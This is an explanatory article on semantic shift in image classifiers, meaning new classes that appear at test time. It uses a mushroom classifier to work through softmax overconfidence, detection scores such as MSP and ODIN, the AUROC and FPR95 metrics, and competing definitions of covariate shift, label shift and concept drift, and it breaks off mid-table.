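# Semantic shift in image classifiers: new classes at test time, and how the problem differs from anomaly and novelty detection

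## What is semantic shift, and why does an ordinary classifier miss it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the labels, collect example pictures for each one, and train a model, now nearly always a neural network, to predict the right label. Semantic shift occurs when the classifier later receives pictures of things that are not on the list. It still returns a label from the list, often with a high probability, and nothing in its output indicates that the label is wrong.

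Suppose a developer trains a classifier for mushroom pickers on three known classes, chanterelle, fly agaric and penny bun. A picker then photographs a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms. It is a new class because it isn't among those three. The last layer of the network computes one number, called a logit, for each known class, and a higher logit means a better fit. If the logits are 1.0 for chanterelle, 4.0 for fly agaric and 0.5 for penny bun, the screen shows "fly agaric, 93%".

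The picker is lucky here, because fly agaric is also poisonous, so they leave the mushroom in the wood. If the largest logit had been for penny bun, the classifier would have chosen that label by the same calculation, and the picker would have cooked a death cap.

### Softmax and the closed label list

The 93% comes from softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

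p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C)]

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and C is the number of listed classes. For the death cap the exponentials are 2.72, 54.60 and 1.65, which add up to 58.97. Division gives 4.6% for chanterelle, 92.6% for fly agaric and 2.8% for penny bun. The three shares add up to 100%, and they would do so for any picture at all, including a shoe or television static. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, call softmax closed for this reason: an image from a new class always lands on whichever known class has the largest response. In one of their examples a photograph of rocks comes out as "baseball". *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) likewise traces the closed nature of deep networks to this normalization.

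Softmax also discards information that would have helped, because its probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the death cap's logits gives −9, −6 and −9.5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the common factor cancels in the division. A picture that fits fly agaric badly and the other two species even worse can therefore get the same 93% as a picture that fits fly agaric well. The exponential also turns a lead of 3 between two logits into a probability ratio of about 20 to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence to the exponential's fast growth. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a predicted-class probability of 91%.

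There is a more charitable way to read the 93%, which Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, spell out. The number is a conditional probability: the chance that the mushroom is a fly agaric, given that it belongs to one of the three listed species. By the rule for conditional probability,

p(fly agaric | listed, picture) = p(fly agaric and listed | picture) / p(listed | picture)

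Take their illustrative figures. If a picture has only a 10% chance of showing any listed species, and a 9% chance of showing a fly agaric, the quotient is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. A very doubtful picture yields a very confident answer, and the answer is even correct as far as it goes. The picker's mistake is to read it without the condition. (A real network may not get the conditional probability right either, as its training never included pictures of this sort.)

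Adding a fourth label, "other", and training it on pictures of whatever else grows in the wood would not fully solve the problem, because some picker will sooner or later find a species that was in neither the original list nor the "other" pictures. Bendale and Boult accept such a label for classes that the developer can name beforehand, but note that nobody can train on every possible unknown. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) raise the same objection in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and add that a network that has to separate the known classes from everything else might need to be very large.

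Newer models do not remove the problem by themselves. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model trained on pictures paired with text, can classify without any task-specific training. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user supplies the class names, the model computes how closely the picture matches each name, and softmax again divides 100% among the names. If the user lists three mushrooms but not the death cap, the model will still assign a picture of a death cap to one of those three. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for discovering insect species, attributes a closed-set bias in vision-language models to such limited lists of queries.

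### The exact definition

Let X be the picture and Y its true label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of picture and label in the source of the training data. This determines P(Y), the probability of each label alone. The support of P(Y) is the set of labels with probability above zero, here chanterelle, fly agaric and penny bun. P′ denotes the corresponding distributions at test time, when the classifier is in use.

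Most training rests on the closed-world assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Developers usually measure accuracy under the same assumption, by setting aside some of the labelled pictures and counting how many the classifier gets right. Because these pictures show the same three species, the classifier may get 99% of them right without the test ever revealing the death cap problem. Data are in-distribution (ID) if they match the training distribution in the respect that matters for the task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For the mushroom classifier, that respect is the species.

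Semantic shift then has a short definition. It occurs when there is a label y with

P′(y) > 0 and P(y) = 0.

If 2% of users' pictures show death caps, then P′(death cap) = 0.02 while P(death cap) = 0, so the condition holds. One such label is enough, even if it is rare and all the other pictures show familiar species.

Published definitions of semantic shift all involve new classes at test time, but their wording differs, sometimes enough to change which cases they cover. Yang and colleagues write it as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y). They have new classes in mind, but the inequality also holds when only the proportions of known species change, as in a year when fly agarics are unusually common. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that the label distribution must change so far that new classes appear. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is too strict, because it requires that the training and test labels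 not overlap at all. That fits a benchmark folder containing only new-class images, but a mushroom picker's phone holds photos of both known and new species. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) allows for this mixture. It numbers the new class k + 1, sets its probability to zero in the training source, and lets it appear alongside the k known classes at test time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the new labels as the test labels that are not among the training labels.

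All of these define newness relative to a list of labels. Death caps are common in European woods, and mycologists have known them for centuries, but they are new to this classifier. The definition also needs a list that someone can write down, which is easy for a classifier with three labels. Lin and colleagues argue that no such list exists for vision-language models, which train on open-ended collections of captioned images, and that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images therefore becomes ill-defined.

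### Where the error matters

The mushroom example closely resembles a real dataset. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built from more than 350,000 observations that people submitted to the Atlas of Danish Fungi. The training data end with 2021, and the test data come from 2023. Some species in the open-set version of the test data have no training examples, and the dataset labels them "unknown". This semantic shift arose naturally, because contributors kept submitting species that were not yet in the records.

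Insect monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. New species seldom look odd. According to Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, they may share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones, and the hardest cases are so close to one known species that the classifier confidently labels them as that species. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, want a possible new species to trigger a request for expert help, partly because biologists want to find undescribed species.

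In medicine, Garg and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that was trained on known diseases before COVID-19 appeared. Methods that correct for changes in the frequency of known diseases then fail, because reweighting those diseases can't add a new one. In driving, Yang and colleagues say the system should issue a warning and hand control to the human when it meets an object of a kind it never saw in training. Ahmed and Courville imagine an unfamiliar type of vehicle that moves differently from ordinary cars, a scenario they call contrived.

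### Scores and thresholds

A detector adds the option to reject a picture, which softmax lacks. For each picture x, it computes a detection score S(x), which should be high for known classes and low for new ones. If S(x) is above a threshold δ, the detector accepts the picture and keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise it flags the picture, and the app can withhold the label and advise the picker to ask an expert.

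The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the class probabilities that the classifier already computes. For the death cap it is 0.93. With δ = 0.90, the detector accepts the picture and the picker reads "fly agaric". Raising δ to 0.95 makes it flag the death cap, but also every genuine fly agaric that scores below 0.95. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) presents the same baseline as 1 − MSP, an estimate of the probability that the true label is off the list. For the death cap this gives 0.07, which is far too low because the death cap is not on the list.

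Although softmax is the source of the problem, the order of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) scores can be informative even when their size is not. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit classifier images of typeface letters, the average top probability was 92%, even though letters belong to none of its classes. But a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen letter about 85% of the time. Bendale and Boult argue that a threshold on the output probability rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs are uncertain. The two positions are compatible, because MSP can rank pictures fairly well and still give a high score to a death cap that resembles a fly agaric. No threshold will catch that death cap without also flagging many real fly agarics. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that MSP remains in wide use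 as a baseline, including for CLIP.

Developers choose the threshold based on which errors they will tolerate. They commonly set it so that 95% of known-class images pass, which they can do using only known-class images.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures dominate the reporting of results. AUROC is the probability that a random known-class image gets a more in-distribution score than a random new-class image. A perfect detector reaches 1 and a coin toss 0.5. (Many papers multiply by 100.)

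Suppose three known-class pictures score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two new-class pictures score 0.93 (the death cap) and 0.40. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one known and one new picture. The known picture at 0.95 scores higher than both new ones, while those at 0.90 and 0.60 score higher than only the one at 0.40. The known picture therefore scores higher in 4 of the 6 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

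The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", refers to another route to the same number. Lower the threshold step by step and record what passes:

| Threshold | Known-class images accepted | New-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.92 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

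A plot of the share of known-class images accepted against the share of new-class images accepted has height 1/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and 1 over the second half. The area under the curve is 1/6 + 1/2, again about 0.67.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. FPR95 is the share of new-class images wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. A lower FPR95 is better. With only three known pictures, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must be below 0.60. The detector then accepts the death cap and rejects the other new picture, so FPR95 is 50%.

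For the "false positive" in the name, the known classes count as positive, as they do in Liang and colleagues and in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). A false positive is therefore a death cap that passes as a listed species. This puzzles newcomers, who expect an alarm to be the positive result. Some papers instead count the new classes as positive and report how many known-class images they flag when they catch 95% of the new ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another and switch between the two versions without explanation. AUROC is the same whichever side counts as positive.

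A method can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested MSP against photographs of scenes. AUROC was 94.8%, but FPR95 was 39.3%, so the network accepted about two in five of the scenes as one of the ten classes. The two measures can also rank methods in opposite order. In the insect comparison of Tan and colleagues, on pictures from Barro Colorado Island, the method ASCOOD has a better AUROC than the method OODD (81.1% against 78.0%) but twice the FPR95 (81.5% against 40.5%). Their own method, which learns from pictures of additional insect species during training, reaches an AUROC of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 16.1%.

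Those last figures don't show what share of alarms would be genuine, because neither measure depends on how common new classes are. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a new species, a detector that accepts 95% of the known-class pictures flags about 50 of the other 990. With an FPR95 of 16.1%, it also flags about 8 of the 10 new ones, so about one alarm in seven is genuine. For this reason, Ahmed and Courville report precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of new-class images caught) instead of AUROC. Whether one in seven is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. Picek and colleagues note that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the reverse mistake at worst leaves someone with no mushrooms.

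## How does semantic shift differ from covariate shift, label shift and concept drift?

The pictures that users submit can differ from the training pictures in ways that have nothing to do with new species. The general name for any difference between the two sets is dataset shift, which *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines as a change in the joint distribution between training and test, P(X,Y) ≠ P′(X,Y). Semantic shift is one kind of dataset shift, and the other kinds call for different remedies.

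Moreno-Torres and colleagues wanted to standardize the terminology. For covariate shift alone, they found definitions in which P(Y|X) stays fixed, one in which it changes, and a paper with two non-equivalent definitions. Their effort had limited success. Ten years later, in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) still found "concept shift" used both for a change in P(Y|X) and for any sudden change.

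### The standard definitions

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes how often each kind of picture appears, regardless of species, and P(Y) is the share of pictures that show each species. P(Y|X) is the labelling rule, which is the probability of each species for a given picture. P(X|Y) describes what pictures of a given species look like.

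Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between the two factorizations by asking what causes what. Card fraud is their example of an X → Y problem, because the customer's behaviour determines whether the label "fraud" applies. Diagnosis is usually a Y → X problem, because the disease produces the symptoms. Mushrooms are like diseases in this respect, since the species determines the look. The definitions are then:

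- Covariate shift occurs in X → Y problems when P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Prior probability shift, also called label shift, occurs in Y → X problems when P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Concept shift, their name for concept drift, occurs in X → Y problems when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. In Y → X problems it occurs when P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays the same.

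None of these mentions a class that was absent from training.

Later work on images has largely kept the formulas and dropped the causal conditions. Those conditions lead to odd results. Suppose users start to photograph the three listed species in snow, so that each species looks different but its share of the photos stays the same. In a Y → X problem, that is concept shift by the definition above, although image researchers would call it covariate shift. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, object to the causal conditions for other reasons. In many real tasks, some inputs influence the label, others result from it, and others share a cause with it. Many learning systems also use only the correlations.

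The causal conditions do have one use, which is to prevent one event from fitting the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. Suppose every picture shows its species beyond doubt, and penny buns become more common. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, which fits the formula for label shift. But P(X) also changes, because more pictures show penny buns, while the correct label for each picture stays the same, so the formula for covariate shift fits as well.

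### Four changes to the mushroom classifier

In this example, the training set has equal numbers of pictures of chanterelles, fly agarics and penny buns. The table shows what happens to each distribution in four cases and gives each case's usual name.

| What happens | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Y∣X) | P(X∣Y) | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users photograph the listed species in snow | Changes | Same | Same | Changes | Covariate shift |
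| A good season for penny buns alters the species' shares | Changes | Changes | Changes only for ambiguous pictures | Same | Label shift |
| Taxonomists move some specimens from one listed species to another | Same | Changes, unless the moves balance out | Changes | Changes | Concept drift |
| Death caps make up 10% of the pictures | Changes in practice | Changes | Changes for pictures that could show a listed species or a death cap | Same for the listed species; undefined in training for the death cap | Semantic shift |

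The snow case assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, but if no training picture contained snow, the training distribution didn't define P(Y|X) for snowy pictures. "Same" then means that a mycologist would name the mushroom by the same rule as before, and that the new conditions don't make one species look like another. A phone camera with a strong brown cast might make chanterelles look the way penny buns looked in training, so the same picture would need a different label.

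Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, illustrate this with a single feature whose average rises by two units in both classes. Instances of one class then take values that the other class used to have, so P(X) and P(Y|X) both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues do not name such combined changes because they think them rarer than the other kinds of shift and currently impossible to solve. Souza and colleagues see no reason to believe that they are rare. That seems right for images, since changes of lighting and camera are common.

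Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the harm from covariate shift with an example that doesn't fit their own definition. They place one class around −1.5 and the other around 1.5 on a single feature, then move the second class to 0.5. They report that the best boundary between the classes moves too. With equal classes, it would move from 0 to −0.5. But the boundary that gives the fewest errors depends only on P(Y|X), so if it moved, P(Y|X) changed, which their definition of covariate shift rules out. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) correctly states that the best possible classifier stays the same under covariate shift, but the trained classifier may perform worse because it was fitted to a different mix of inputs.

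Souza and colleagues note that label shift can alter the labelling rule, and the season case shows why. Suppose a certain kind of blurred picture is equally common among photographs of chanterelles and penny buns and never occurs with fly agarics. If the three species have equal shares in training, such a picture has a 50% chance of showing a penny bun. If the season then brings 15% chanterelles, 40% fly agarics and 45% penny buns, the chance rises to 75%, because penny buns are now three times as common as chanterelles, even though neither species has changed.

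In the taxonomic case, users' pictures don't change, but the correct label for some of them does, and the classifier keeps giving the old one. Such a revision is plausible among close relatives, though not for these three species. If we treat the label as something experts read off the specimen, this is an X → Y problem and the change is concept shift. If we treat the species as the cause of the specimen's appearance, both P(Y) and P(X|Y) have changed, which is one of the combinations that Moreno-Torres and colleagues leave unnamed.

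### Why P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) is too wide

Yang and colleagues define semantic shift with an inequality that also covers label shift, and Gabetni and colleagues still use the same definition. The inequality normally covers the taxonomists' revision too, so the snow is the only one of the four cases in the table that it reliably excludes.

Only the death caps meet the support condition, which requires a label with P′(y) > 0 and P(y) = 0. The condition rightly excludes the disappearance of a class, for which Bayram and colleagues record the term "concept deletion". If fly agarics died out, P(Y) would change, but the classifier would still have a correct label for every picture.

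Yang and colleagues add in words that the labels of out-of-distribution samples must not overlap with the training labels, and Gabetni and colleagues refer to unseen classes. The inequality is loose shorthand, but readers who know the field will supply the missing condition. A newcomer who implements the formula literally will get a detector that raises an alarm whenever a good season makes penny buns more common, even if no new class has appeared.

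Label shift is a property of a collection of pictures. No single photograph of a penny bun is out of place, however many there are, so there is nothing to reject. If the developer knows or can estimate the new shares, Bayes' rule corrects the classifier's probabilities without any retraining:

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × P′(y) / P(y)

For the blurred picture, the correction multiplies the chanterelle's 0.5 by 0.15/0.333 and the penny bun's 0.5 by 0.45/0.333. Rescaled to sum to 1, these products become 25% and 75%, as before. For a death cap, the formula gives 0 × 0.10/0, which is undefined. The old probabilities don't include a usable value for the death cap, so the only safe course is to withhold the label.

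### A new class that leaves the inputs unchanged

Every detector described so far uses only the image, so it can detect new classes only if they change the distribution of images. Yang and colleagues hold that they always do. They write that distribution shift can occur in P(X) alone or in P(Y) and P(X) together, and that a shift in P(Y) "naturally triggers" one in P(X).

A small example shows that this isn't always true. Each input is just a colour. In training, class A is always red, class B is always white, and each makes up half of the data. At test time, 40% of the items belong to A, 40% to B and 20% to a new class C, which is half red and half white.

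| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A, B, C | 50%, 50%, 0% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| P(red) | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| P(A given red) | 1 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| P(C given red) | 0 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 |

This is semantic shift by the support condition, although P(X) has not changed. A fifth of the items now get a wrong label. No detection score can help, because any score computed from the colour has the same distribution for C as for the known classes combined. AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. FPR95 is 100%, because each colour makes up half of the known-class items, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them must accept both colours.

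Webb and colleagues make a weaker claim, which the colour example does not contradict, that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes. This follows from the first factorization, because each label's share is the sum, over all inputs, of P(y|x) times P(x). If both factors stay fixed, the share does too. In the colour example, the change in P(Y) comes entirely from the change in P(Y|X).

The taxonomists supply a second counterexample, and a less artificial one. When they move specimens between listed species, the shares change and the pictures don't. If they instead split a listed species and give one half a new name, a label with zero probability in training acquires a positive one without any change in what users photograph. (Whether a renamed half should count as a new class is a separate question.)

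For photographs of a truly different species, Yang and colleagues are nearly always right. Let ε be the new class's share at test time, and suppose the known classes keep their look and their relative shares. Then

P′(X) − P(X) = ε × [P(X|new) − P(X)]

The difference vanishes only if pictures of the new class are distributed exactly like the training pictures as a whole, which nobody would expect of death caps. But the factor ε keeps the difference small. With 10% death caps, at most a tenth of the probability can move from one kind of picture to another, however odd death caps look. A statistical test that compares two batches of pictures may therefore need many pictures to detect the difference.

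The formula also concerns the full pictures, while a detector usually works from features a network has extracted. If those features record little besides cap colour, and the new species shares its colours with the listed ones, the detector faces nearly the same problem as in the red and white example. Better features could then help, although no method could help in the example itself.

### Concept drift in research on data streams

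Researchers in a separate tradition study data streams, which are data that arrive continuously, such as network traffic or card transactions. They use "concept drift" much more broadly than for a change in the labelling rule. Webb and colleagues adopt Gama and colleagues' definition of a concept as the whole joint distribution P(X,Y), and define concept drift as any change in that distribution between two times. Under this definition, concept drift is dataset shift that occurs over time, and all four mushroom cases qualify.

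Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, likewise use "concept drift" to mean unforeseeable changes in the distribution of streaming data. Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, in *A survey on concept drift adaptation*, use the term primarily for a change in the relation between the input and the target. Their example is a reader whose interests change while the stream of news stays much the same. They call this "real" concept drift, but add in a footnote that the other types are concept drift too. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2019), in *GMM-VRD*, divide changes in the joint distribution the same way, into real drift in P(Y|X) and virtual drift in the inputs.

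The broad sense is useful to an operator who first wants to know whether something has changed. The Drift Detection Method, which Bayram and colleagues describe as widely used, illustrates both the benefit and the drawback. It tracks the classifier's error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i) after i predictions, and records the lowest value of each so far. It signals drift when p + s reaches the lowest p plus three times the lowest s.

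Suppose the mushroom classifier got 5% of its first 1,000 pictures wrong, and one in ten of the pictures after that shows a death cap. The classifier mislabels all of the death caps, so its error rate on new pictures rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The alarm goes off after about 170 more pictures, about 17 of them death caps. A taxonomic revision that caused as many errors would set off the same alarm. The operator learns that the model has got worse, but not why or which pictures to withhold. The method also needs the true labels soon after each prediction, and someone picking mushrooms in a wood can't supply them.

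Webb and colleagues therefore call a change in P(Y|X) class drift and a change in P(X) covariate drift, adding "pure" when the other distribution stays fixed. A single event can be both, as in the good season, when P(X) changes and P(Y|X) also changes for the blurred pictures.

Webb and colleagues also add to the confusion by listing "prior probability shift" as a synonym for class drift and crediting Moreno-Torres and colleagues with a version of that definition. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the term by P(Y). Webb and colleagues then object that the definition excludes an obvious case, in which a factory makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate, and improves one so that its rate falls to 5%. The objection fails because this case is concept shift in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' X → Y version, where P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes.

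### Concept evolution

Researchers who study data streams call the arrival of new classes concept evolution. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, use this term and treat the problem as separate from concept drift and ignored by most stream classifiers. Masud, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Addressing concept-evolution in concept-drifting data streams*, keep the same separation and extend the work to several new classes that arrive at once. Concept evolution is closer to semantic shift than anything in the broad definition of drift, and the term has the advantage that an operator who reads it knows to look for a new class.

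The 2009 method also uses the similarity between unusual items, which a score for a single picture leaves out. It cuts the stream into chunks, trains one classifier on each labelled chunk, and lets a fixed number of them vote. When an item lies far from all the training data, the method filters out cases that noise or drift could explain and holds the rest in a buffer. If enough of the held items lie close to one another, it declares a new class. Thirty strange mushroom photographs that resemble one another suggest a new species more strongly than one does. Waiting for similar items delays the decision, and although the method sets a time limit, a mushroom picker may not want to wait for more photographs. The method also assumes that each class lies apart from the others, so it would miss class C in the red and white example.

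The two traditions also define new classes differently. Masud and colleagues call a class novel if no classifier in the current ensemble was trained on it. Webb and colleagues treat "novel class appearance" as a special case of concept drift and define it by P(Y=y) = 0 at time t and P(Y=y) > 0 at a later time u. Their example is a website that adds an option for users to click. If t is the training period, this definition is the same as the support condition for semantic shift.

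If t can be any earlier time, the definitions give different results. Chanterelles may have zero probability in January and a positive one in July, so Webb and colleagues' formula counts them as a novel class every summer, even though the classifier learned them long ago. Masud and colleagues' definition avoids this as long as some classifier in the ensemble was trained on chanterelles. But the ensemble replaces its least accurate members as new chunks of data arrive, so a species that is absent long enough can become novel again, which is correct because none of the remaining classifiers was trained on it.

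### When "semantic shift" covers concept drift

Recent surveys of out-of-distribution data have merged semantic shift with concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Concept/Semantic-shift" and describes it as the emergence of novel classes in the test phase. Its formal definition, however, is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. An advantage of this definition is that it covers the red and white example, where class C shows up in P(Y|X) but not in P(X).

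The definition fits new classes badly in other ways. It counts the taxonomic revision as semantic shift, though no new class is involved. It also counts label shift as covariate shift in some cases and semantic shift in others. A good season for penny buns is covariate shift if the species are unmistakable, because P(Y|X) stays the same, but semantic shift if some pictures are ambiguous, because P(Y|X) then changes. Nor does the definition clearly cover the most obvious new classes. If the colour example gains a class D whose members are always blue, P(Y|X) stays the same for red and white. For blue it had no value in training, so strictly there is nothing for it to differ from. Tamang and colleagues clearly want to include such cases, because they mention test objects that look like nothing in the training set.

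In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use "semantic shift" to cover two changes. The first is label shift, where P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) doesn't; their example is an added class. The second is concept shift, where the definition of a label changes as new knowledge becomes available. They regard both as gaps in knowledge that somebody has to identify. The grouping makes sense for a safety engineer, because a new species and a redefined species both require the developers to revisit their list of labels.

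It is less useful to anyone building a detector. Under their formula for concept shift, P(X) stays the same, so an image detector has nothing to find when a species is redefined, though it can usually find something when a death cap appears. Their list of causes also doesn't match the formulas. It includes a change in camera angle, which belongs under covariate shift because it alters how the objects look but not their labels.

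Applied literally to the mushroom cases, these vocabularies produce the following names.

| | Snow | Good season for penny buns | Specimens moved between listed species | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues, species as cause | Concept shift | Prior probability shift | No name | No separate name |
| Webb and colleagues | Pure covariate drift | Covariate drift, plus class drift if pictures are ambiguous | Pure class drift | Novel class appearance |
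| Bayram and colleagues | Virtual drift | Prior-probability shift | Actual drift | Concept evolution |
| Tamang and colleagues | Covariate shift | Covariate shift, or semantic shift if pictures are ambiguous | Semantic shift | Semantic shift |
| Hodge and colleagues | Covariate shift | Semantic shift (label shift) | Semantic shift (concept shift) | Semantic shift (label shift) |

Bayram and colleagues classify concept evolution, the appearance of new classes, as a change in P(Y), alongside changes in class proportions, but they give it a separate name. Hodge and colleagues use the same name for a surge in a known class, such as penny buns, and the first appearance of a new one, such as death caps.

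## Why does "out-of-distribution" usually mean "from a class not seen in training"?

Most researchers who build out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors use the term only for new classes, although it literally applies to any picture from a different source than the training pictures, including a chanterelle photographed in snow. Lu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defines the task as finding test samples outside the training categories, and Yang and colleagues call detecting semantic shift the mainstream of the field.

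The narrow use has a practical basis. The mushroom classifier is bound to mislabel a death cap, but it may well recognize a chanterelle in snow, as its developers want it to. However, the term originally had a wider meaning, and some researchers think detectors should detect something else entirely.

### The first experiments

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining "out-of-distribution detection". They asked whether a trained classifier will misclassify an example and whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Neither question mentions classes. They used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to answer both.

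MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The out-of-distribution pictures for the other question came from other datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MSP separated each network's own test pictures from photographs of scenes with AUROCs of 95% and 91%. For the digit classifier, it reached 96% against other handwritten characters. According to the 2021 survey, earlier work on deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary data, so reusing existing datasets made evaluation easier.

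Hendrycks and Gimpel used "out-of-distribution" broadly in their tests on text and speech. They trained a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews by amateurs, then used product reviews and snippets from professional film critics as out-of-distribution data. Those reviews are also favourable or unfavourable, so the existing labels cover them. Hendrycks and Gimpel also mixed speech recordings with noise from airports, restaurants and trains, which leaves the spoken sounds the same. None of these tests contains a new class, so the narrow definition would exclude them. AUROC was 94% to 95% for the reviews and at least 98% for the noisy speech.

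Only the experiments on classifying texts by subject used training classes and withheld classes from the same dataset. AUROC was 75% with 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects withheld, compared with 92% and 95% on two collections of news stories.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also thought it could be useful to detect a changed input that the network handles well. In a second speech experiment, noise raised the error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. MSP detected the changed recordings with an average AUROC of 80%, while an extra component they trained on clean and artificially distorted recordings reached 97%. An engineer could use such a detector to notice a failing microphone even if the transcripts are still fine.

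Later work on images mostly copied the design that treats one dataset as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution. Two datasets usually differ both in their classes and in how their images look, so a high score doesn't show which difference the detector is responding to.

### The argument for flagging only semantic shift

Ahmed and Courville object to this design because of what users need. Real-world pictures differ from the training pictures in many ways that don't matter to the task, such as the camera or the image compression, and a good classifier should give the same answer despite these differences. But if the object itself is of a new kind, the user needs a warning. A detector that raises an alarm for every change would therefore work against the robustness that developers are trying to achieve.

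Which changes count as semantic depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes. For a system that recognizes objects, the bed is still a bed, and lowering its confidence because of the kitchen would be a bias. Ahmed and Courville conclude that OOD detection is too broad to be meaningful until someone states the context, and that a detector should flag only shifts that are semantic in that context. The mushroom classifier's context is species identification, so its detector should flag a death cap but ignore snow.

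Much of this argument depends on what a classifier *should* do. But a real network may fail on snowy pictures, and then the user needs a warning about those too.

#### A detector that knows only pixel values

To show how easy the old benchmarks were, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that has no information about objects. They modelled the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 as a mixture of three bell curves. The detector flags a picture if its pixel values are improbable under those mixtures.

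They report average precision, which is the fraction of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. Each threshold is weighted by how many more new-class images it catches than the one before. The pixel detector scored between 96.84% and 99.77% on four of the five standard comparisons for CIFAR-10. On the fifth, which uses cropped scene pictures from the LSUN dataset, it scored only 58.06%. But many of those crops are nearly uniform in colour and texture, and a simple measure of the amount of edge in each image scored about 87.5% on them.

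Another flaw is that TinyImageNet, one of the usual comparison datasets, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. The benchmark therefore penalizes a detector for correctly accepting a dog image as in-distribution.

The benchmark that Ahmed and Courville recommend instead withholds one class at a time. They train a network on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, test whether it flags the tenth, and repeat this until each class has had its turn. All the pictures now come from the same collection, so many accidental differences between datasets disappear. On this test the pixel detector's average precision was 11.17%. A random detector would get about 10%, because the withheld class supplies a tenth of the test pictures. (Average precision depends on that share, so the drop from 99% to 11% overstates the difference somewhat. The closeness to chance is the more telling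 fact.)

They also built harder versions from related classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives average precision in percent for MSP and ODIN. ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, rescales the logits and slightly alters each picture before computing the score.

| Dataset | Classes | Random detector | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
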